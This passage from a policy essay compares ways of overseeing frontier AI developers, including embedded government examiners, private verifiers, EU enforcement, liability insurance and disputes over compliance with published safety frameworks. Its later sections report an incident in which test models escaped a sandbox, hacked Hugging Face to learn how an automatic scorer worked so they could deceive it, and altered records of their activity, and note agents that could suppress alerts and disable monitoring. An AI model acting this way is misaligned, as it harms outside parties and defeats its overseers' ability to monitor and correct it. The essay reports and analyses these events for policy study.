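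ARI wants government teams to test the models and a separate standing team to examine how each company works, because the two methods catch different failures. A test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an examination can show that the company never ran the test.

Private verifiers would come in later, one risk area at a time, once the regulator had certified that enough qualified firms existed.

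| Phase | Who checks compliance | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| One | Government | Government |
| Two | Government, and a verifier chosen by the developer | Government |
| Three | A verifier chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government, which still does a share of the examinations | Government |

ARI expects the workload to force this change, because officials probably could not keep up as developers and risk areas multiplied. In the earlier example of a developer that could shop among five auditors, a further check by an assigned auditor cut the share of false claims getting through from 67% to about 13%. ARI's third phase would make that further check routine.

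Repeating some examinations itself would also help the government catch careless verifiers. Suppose it repeats one examination in ten and catches 80% of the false claims in those it repeats. A verifier that wrongly passed one developer every year would then have an 8% chance of being caught each year, and about a 34% chance over five years. Repeating more examinations would raise those chances, and the government could probably afford to do so because there are only a handful of developers.

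Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one company. Verifiers and government teams would rotate, and the law would restrict moves between examining a developer and working for it. Verifiers might have some protection from lawsuits at first, but would lose it once the government relied on their work. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would give them lasting immunity in most cases.

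ARI defines an adequate framework as one that meets current federal standards. This gives examiners something definite to check, but it leaves the difficult judgement to whoever writes the standards. If a standard is weak, an examiner could truthfully certify that a framework meets it. ARI's blueprint is stricter than the FRONTIER Act about disagreements. If the examiners and the developer dispute whether a safeguard is good enough, ARI thinks further development or deployment should stop until they resolve it. Under the Act, a developer could usually publish the criticism and carry on.

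### What bank examiners have achieved

The standing team would be modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks. A dedicated team of examiners monitors each bank all year, reads its internal reports, questions its managers, and rates its capital, access to cash and controls. When the examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a formal finding that it must fix. If it doesn't, the Federal Reserve can restrict its business. The ratings and findings are confidential, so depositors have to trust that the examiners would act on any problems they found.

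Research suggests that closer attention from government examiners makes banks safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared banks of similar size that received different amounts of attention. Each Federal Reserve district gives the most attention to its largest banks, so a bank of a given size may get close attention in one district and much less in another. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but grew as fast and were as profitable.

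*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines a case in which supervision weakened. In 1983 a regional supervisor of savings institutions moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The move had nothing to do with how safe those institutions were, so this is fairly good evidence that examiners reduce risk-taking.

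Silicon Valley Bank shows how supervision can fail even when examiners notice problems. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. In March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and it collapsed. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew. When they did identify problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks.

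An AI developer can change faster than that bank did, which makes ARI's rule that work stops during a dispute more important. Without such a rule, a standing team could write 31 accurate findings about a model and the company could still release it.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

California may try something similar before Congress does. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. The bill would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, according to her official summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). A developer could not choose a lenient evaluator, which it might be able to do under the Illinois act.

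The bill defines large developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. A rich laboratory that had not yet sold anything would therefore face the strongest duties under the bill but escape them under the FRONTIER Act. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the bill, explains that the bill also lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the European figure.

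California's proposed Assure Act would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. The orders could also halt the training of a model, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

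Bauer-Kahan argues that it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report recent incidents in which they lost control of models, so the public depended on companies volunteering the information. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the state's Department of Justice are co-sponsoring the bill. Bonta is the only official who can sue under SB 53, and he evidently wants a stronger law to enforce.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for evaluators inside laboratories a week earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the industry's pace. Government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government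 could also block a release, or even internal training, if the risk was unacceptable, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. An annual auditor mostly sees the records a company has kept, whereas someone who works there might notice when a manager cancels a test or moves a release date forward. Amodei argues that without such evaluators, outsiders have little reason to believe a company's account of its safety. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he also wants auditors to stage simulated cyberattacks to check how well a company protects its model weights, and the company would find it hard to dismiss a successful attack.

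This is a remarkable position for the head of a leading developer, though it fits Amodei's earlier ones. In June Amodei called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. That month Anthropic (2026) also published proposals for government that would require developers to use external evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposals include a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

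Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. But Amodei argues against relying on self-regulation because a single company's defection could put the public at risk. A company that defects is also unlikely to invite evaluators in. Amodei would accept either public examiners or licensed private ones, so his essay supports ARI on the need for outside judgement but not on who should provide it. The two largely agree on state law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and ARI would also leave states free to go further.

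### What the European AI Office can demand

The European Union already has a public examiner for general-purpose AI. Under its Code of Practice, a developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of adopting it. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also file a report explaining how it assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. It can file the report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and files an interim report. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them to officials, which goes further than describing an "approach" under SB 53.

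The code also expects developers to have independent outsiders test their models. It makes exceptions for a model that is no riskier than one already shown to be acceptable, and for a developer that searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second case is realistic because assessors are scarce, but a regulator would need to check how hard the company had looked.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents and fine a company that supplies misleading ones. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or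 withdraw it from the European market. These powers come from the AI Act, so they apply even to companies that have not signed the code.

Europe already has much of what ARI wants, except a standing team inside each company and a fixed minimum that frameworks must meet. Four months is too short to judge how well the powers work, and the developers' filings are mostly confidential. Even an unused power to inspect can improve a filing, because a company has more reason to report a test score correctly if it knows officials could repeat the test. That effect depends on the office having people who can do so.

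### Too few examiners

The United States would start with very few government examiners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, has a budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). At its recent rate, OpenAI takes in that much revenue in about three hours and 20 minutes. Developers currently submit models to CAISI voluntarily and can stop at any time.

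Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, whichever kind of examiner it chooses. The money could easily come from fees, which large American banks already pay to cover the cost of their supervision. Five AI developers paying $20 million each would raise $100 million. Hiring is harder, because people who can find a flaw in a frontier model's safety tests can earn far more at the company that built it. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, which would help, but a government salary is still unlikely to match an offer that includes shares in a fast-growing AI company.

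Private verifiers would recruit from the same small group of people. They could offer better pay, which is an advantage, but every expert they hired would be one fewer for the government office that has to license the verifiers and check their work. The loss of the staff who did not move to Dallas is a warning that a public examiner with the right legal powers but too few people may not restrain anyone.

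Another worry is that government examiners would be too slow. Sexton notes that AI companies release frontier models every few months, whereas the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. A standing team would reduce the delay because it would already know the company and could test early versions. But it would be under pressure to finish before the planned release date, and if it were short of staff, it might be tempted to accept the company's own results.

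### Orders without published criteria

The most serious objection to government control comes from the US government's actions in 2026. An executive order in June created a voluntary arrangement for officials to see leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, on June 12, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then let them return on July 1. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice.

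According to Sexton, the order against Anthropic followed no systematic finding that Fable 5 was riskier than its rivals. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and reported it to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. In November it was still refusing to release information about its testing arrangement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

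An order of this kind gives the public little assurance about any model. A decision to ban or allow a model is evidence about its safety only if officials would probably have decided differently had the model been more or less dangerous. Sexton suspects that Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may have influenced the order, and nobody outside the government can rule that out without knowing the criteria.

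This objection applies more to unlimited discretion than to public examiners. ARI also objects to such discretion, and would let only senior officials in named posts issue emergency orders, under criteria written into the law. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Amodei likewise wants a "well-defined administrative process" for any decision to block a model. Neither safeguard would guarantee a correct decision, but a company could challenge a bad one, and the public might learn the government's reasons.

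Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to suspend a model after an IVO warned about it, so private verifiers may offer less protection from politics than they seem to. Sexton also points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block it.

### Two meanings of capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies ask for rules they can afford in order to burden smaller rivals. Anthropic, Amodei's company, does have an interest here. Karpf, a critic of the industry who also favours regulation, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

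Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in California's new bills apply only to frontier laboratories, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for a start-up that builds products on other companies' models, but less convincing for a challenger that has just crossed a spending threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take up a tenth of a $100 million research budget, but only about two hours of OpenAI's revenue. A fee that rose with a company's spending would reduce the problem.

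Sacks's charge also does not show that the rules would be ineffective, because a company can profit from an honest inspection that its rivals must undergo too.

Capture can also mean that examiners gradually adopt the outlook of the company they examine, which is more dangerous for assurance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to study its supervision. His 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks, and some of the staff interviewed used the word "capture". An evaluator who eats lunch with an AI laboratory's engineers every day, and may hope to work there, would face the same pressure to defer.

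Rotation can expose this kind of leniency. Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the two groups' ratings of the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often. The state examiners seem to have been more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy. California would face a similar temptation to be lenient with AI developers, which are among its most valuable companies. ARI's plan to rotate examiners and review marked differences between their findings is therefore sensible.

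### Liability and insurance instead of examiners

Some legal scholars would rely less on any examiner and make developers pay for the harm they cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability, under which a developer would pay even if nobody could prove it was careless. A company that knows more about its models than any official does would then have a financial reason to look for hidden dangers. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

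Insurance could make a vague safety claim more definite. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe. To break even before its own costs, an insurer would need a yearly premium of about $10 million if it puts the yearly risk at 0.1%, or about $100 million if it puts the risk at 1%. The developer would have to do more than call the risk "low", because it has to convince an insurer that will lose money if that is wrong.

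There is evidence that pricing insurance by risk can reduce ordinary accidents. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for clean-ups, leaving owners to buy private insurance priced by risk. But fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous.

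Insurance against false statements has a poorer record. Listed companies insure their directors against shareholder lawsuits, many of which allege misleading disclosure. Baker and Griffith interviewed people across that market for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered or improve their conduct. An AI developer insured on similar terms might pay a somewhat higher premium for a poor safety record without anyone checking its next system card.

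Catastrophes also cost more than a company can pay. If a developer has $200 billion in assets and creates a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but its expected liability is at most $2 billion. It would therefore have at most a fifth of the financial incentive it needs. An insurer with a $10 billion limit has even less incentive, because it owes nothing more for damage above that limit. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the company pays while it still can. A court would then have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and examiners and developers disagree on that same question.

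Liability can still support public examination. ARI would let people sue a developer that had passed every check, so an examiner's approval would not end the company's responsibility. An insurer could also ask for the examiner's findings before setting a price, if the law let the developer share them. Without those findings or its own inspectors, the insurer would have to base its price largely on what the developer told it.

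## Whether published frameworks have bound developers since 2026

SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and in November California's Attorney General sued. These events are the best evidence so far on whether binding frameworks change what developers do, but most of the record is accusations and replies, with few independent findings.

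### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. A High model could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI could not confirm that GPT-5.3-Codex was that capable, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests.

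Because of that decision, OpenAI restricted the release. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests, could send risky traffic to a weaker model, and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. The dispute was about a separate requirement for safeguards against the model acting against OpenAI's intentions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards for each level of capability in a table. For High cybersecurity capability, one entry for large-scale internal deployment is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". The entry sets no further condition, but the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack,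 without human direction.

The watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these misalignment safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the system card, where it had explained that it meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that the model lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

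Both readings have some support in the text, but the critics' reading seems more natural. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard answers the risk described beside it, and the risk beside this one involves autonomy. However, a separate entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if an autonomous model is High in any category, so the cybersecurity entry would add little if it applied only to autonomous models. The doubt existed before OpenAI raised it in 2026, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had added the word "probably" to its summary of this requirement.

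Even on OpenAI's reading, the company complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the published evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. In simulated networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 attack scenarios, up from eight for the previous Codex model. But it solved none of the challenges that the security laboratory Irregular uses to test whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

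| Point in dispute | Published evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the clause applies to a model without long-range autonomy | An entry with no condition, beside a risk that has one | A court's reading of the framework |
| Whether the model had long-range autonomy | Substitute tests and OpenAI's opinion | An agreed test, and access to the model |
| Whether OpenAI used it internally on a large scale | A statement that monitoring covered all internal Codex use in standard software | Usage records |
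| Whether the safeguards met the High standard | OpenAI's statement that its monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report | Internal records of all the safeguards in place |

Outsiders could not tell from published material whether OpenAI had broken the law. They also could not tell whether the state was investigating, because the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

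A looser promise in the same framework drew much less attention. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before the release, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for ways past one layer of the safeguards. Of their 21 submissions, six got past it on all six test requests and another 14 on at least four. Britain's AI Security Institute found a general method of its own in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because a successful attacker would still face account monitoring and possible suspension. That judgment may be right, but it is hard to think of a test result that would clearly have broken the promise.

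### A strict promise and a binding one

SB 53 may not make the Preparedness Framework binding. Nolan treated the framework's commitments as legally binding in a February article but called the framework voluntary in a later one. The act binds a developer to the framework it publishes to comply, and a company can write a separate document for that purpose.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and the framework exists alongside the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the new document is much thinner because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because the company designed the framework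 to be easy to pass. This is an advocate's reading, and a company with a general framework may still do careful work. But it matches what sceptics of mandated statements expected, which was that companies would keep their detailed promises voluntary and make only vague ones legally binding.

SB 53 still gives the voluntary policy some legal force, because its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers what a developer says about any of its policies. Anthropic could legally drop a voluntary promise, but it would break the law if it falsely claimed to have kept one.

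Anthropic's policy had committed the company to put certain safeguards in place, or pause, if a model reached certain capabilities. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

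Karnofsky helped write the policy, so his account deserves weight. It suggests that a strict promise can distort the measurement meant to trigger it. If crossing a threshold would set a company back months, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to decide that the model fell just short. Removing the pause reduces that temptation but also removes the protection. A law that made every developer pause at the same threshold would address Kaplan's complaint about competitors, though not Karnofsky's about pressure. SB 53 instead lets each company choose its own thresholds.

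Google faced a narrower accusation. On February 12 it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher took this as a sign that the new mode had been running on an unannounced model. If Google ran the extra evaluations before February 12, it may have kept its promise to test, but only its own records would show that.

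A numerical threshold makes this sort of conflict easier to see, but a developer can still dispute which models it covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. xAI may have improved that model to meet the rule, or the score may have fallen below the threshold by coincidence.

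### Scoring the frameworks

Two studies from 2025 give a baseline from before the state laws took effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed checklist based on eight promises from 2023. On average, the companies earned about half of the available points overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights. OpenAI had the highest overall score, at 83%.

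*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of the promises themselves, scoring 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other frameworks would still have scored only 52%. The frameworks commonly lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The criteria are demanding, and a framework could lose points for leaving out a practice that the company follows anyway. Still, the two studies suggest that a company can do fairly well at keeping its promises when it has promised little.

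The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute's assessment of the leading developers, found similar weaknesses after SB 53 took effect. The institute, an advocacy organisation, praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and credited its commitments to outside audits, but urged the company to restore the promise to pause and to replace descriptive thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

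Measuring the law's effect would require scoring the same companies on the same criteria before and after January 2026, and preferably comparing them with developers the law doesn't cover. A higher score would show only that the documents had improved, because no one can tell from a checklist whether a company ran the tests it promised.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

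Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, by Forlini (2026), gives the sequence of events from OpenAI's later technical report. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible. The attack had peaked from July 11 to 13, so OpenAI took about a week to realise what had happened.

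Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine the models' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the answers to the test. In a 91-page report, the reviewers corrected this honest mistake. They found that the models already had a way of producing answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. But OpenAI had limited the review to July 7 to 13, which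 left out both the warnings in June and the company's response once it knew.

California's incident-reporting rule apparently did not apply. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. That is plausible, because the act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. But a model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, and Forlini reports that the agents altered records of their own activity. The deception would have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it, which is arguably true here because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. The state would also have to find that the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047,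 told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

If the rule had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to send the state a confidential report. It told the public the day after it found the evidence, although Hugging Face's announcement had already made secrecy difficult. The deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can discover it late and still report it on time.

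### Whether the models had become "Critical"

A model reaches "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets on its own, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that are strong enough.

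Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models met this definition. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that they met it on a plain reading. But he acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the break-in might not have involved the most serious kind of flaw. That doubt affects only the first half of the definition. The second half would depend on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the attack was "novel", terms the definition doesn't explain.

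OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On July 28 it promised to review the matter with its safety committees under the framework after finishing its investigation. It had also shut down and encrypted the research prototype and cut off researchers' access, which ended work on that model regardless of its rating.

Johnston also revived the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said it needed no misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the new incident had operated on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. That is a fair question about those models, but their behaviour in July is weak evidence of what an older model could do in February.

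### A rating that slowed OpenAI down

The best example of a framework changing a developer's conduct came a few weeks later, with a different model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other tasks involving Astra would remain paused until the company moved them to more secure systems.

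OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the framework alone. A new monitoring requirement followed more directly from the rating. After OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with software tools, as it already did during training and tests.

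OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. For $5 million of computing, the monitoring would cost about $1 million, which is the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A developer that pays for this across a whole model family probably isn't motivated by the fine. It may be more worried about another accident, or about how customers and courts would respond to one.

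It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework calls for a halt until the company has specified standards for the Critical level, and the April 2025 commentary noted that those standards did not yet exist. OpenAI let some Astra training continue under its new security requirements. The company complied if those requirements were the missing standards, but it should have stopped completely if they were only a step towards them. The entry lets OpenAI decide, because OpenAI specifies the standards. The company said it would also revise the framework, and it later released GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

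### California's lawsuit

By early September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter's summary of reporting by Politico. Bonta already had some leverage over the company because it had signed a binding agreement with officials when it restructured in 2025. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety.

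At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena (Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The state then sued the company in San Francisco on November 16. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

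The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly told the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them under strict control and constant oversight, and used test environments secure enough to stop them from escaping and doing damage. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

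A claim of constant oversight is about procedure, so monitoring logs could show whether it is true. It is harder to say when a claim of "robust" monitoring becomes false. A court might decide that such assurances are too general to mislead anyone, as one did in the Cigna case under different law.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices and lets the state sue over violations of other laws. SB 53 could therefore play a part in the case, but the state can win without proving that OpenAI violated it. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those remedies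 could cost far more than SB 53's fines. The suit supports the argument that developers have reason to fear making false statements, but it also suggests that California could have punished misleading safety assurances without the new law.

Much of what Boone describes in the lawsuit comes from OpenAI itself. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Supporters of disclosure can say the system is working, because the company's reports gave a prosecutor material he would otherwise have struggled to find. But a company's lawyers might conclude that it should publish less. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports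 it had published since the incident.

Some important information came out only because the state asked for it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In July, OpenAI had publicly described a "small number of cases" in which its models used exposed passwords or similar credentials to get into accounts on other services. The two statements may cover different things. But if the Hugging Face attack was not serious enough to require a report under SB 53, few of the other incidents can have been, so the larger number would probably not have come out under the act alone.

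The state did not get everything it wanted from the subpoena. The complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Either way, the state had to demand records after the damage was done. The proposed ASSURE Act would place examiners inside laboratories, where they could have seen the alerts in June.

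### What less than a year can show

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Written thresholds led OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.3-Codex and monitor Astra more closely, and they gave critics specific wording to hold the company to. But OpenAI wrote those thresholds in April 2025, before SB 53 existed, and might have acted on them without it. Sceptics can point to Anthropic's thinner legal document and OpenAI's claim of ambiguity, but neither proves that the companies did less safety work than they would have done without the law.

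There are also too few developers for a year's record to say much. Suppose that five large developers would each break their framework once every two years on average without a binding law, and once every four years with one. Over 11 months, the expected number of breaches is about 2.3 without the law and 1.1 with it. If breaches occur independently, the chance of seeing no more than one is about 33% in the first case and 68% in the second. Even a law that halved the number of breaches would therefore make such a quiet year only about twice as likely, and that assumes that outsiders find every breach. (The rates are invented.)

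Other pressures on developers began at almost the same time. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties in August, and the publicity after July would have made any developer more careful. Their effects would be hard to separate from SB 53's even with complete records.

More evidence should come in 2027, when California publishes its first anonymised totals of critical safety incidents. Those totals will leave out anything below the reporting threshold, and the state decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below it. The lawsuit could reveal more, because the state could use OpenAI's internal documents to compare what the company said about its monitoring with what its staff knew in June.

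## Whether auditors report honestly on the companies that pay them

California had to subpoena OpenAI and then sue it to try to see its internal records. An auditor could see such records every year without a lawsuit. But Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, as the White House accord already does. That gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's environmental regulator.

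### Pollution audits in Gujarat

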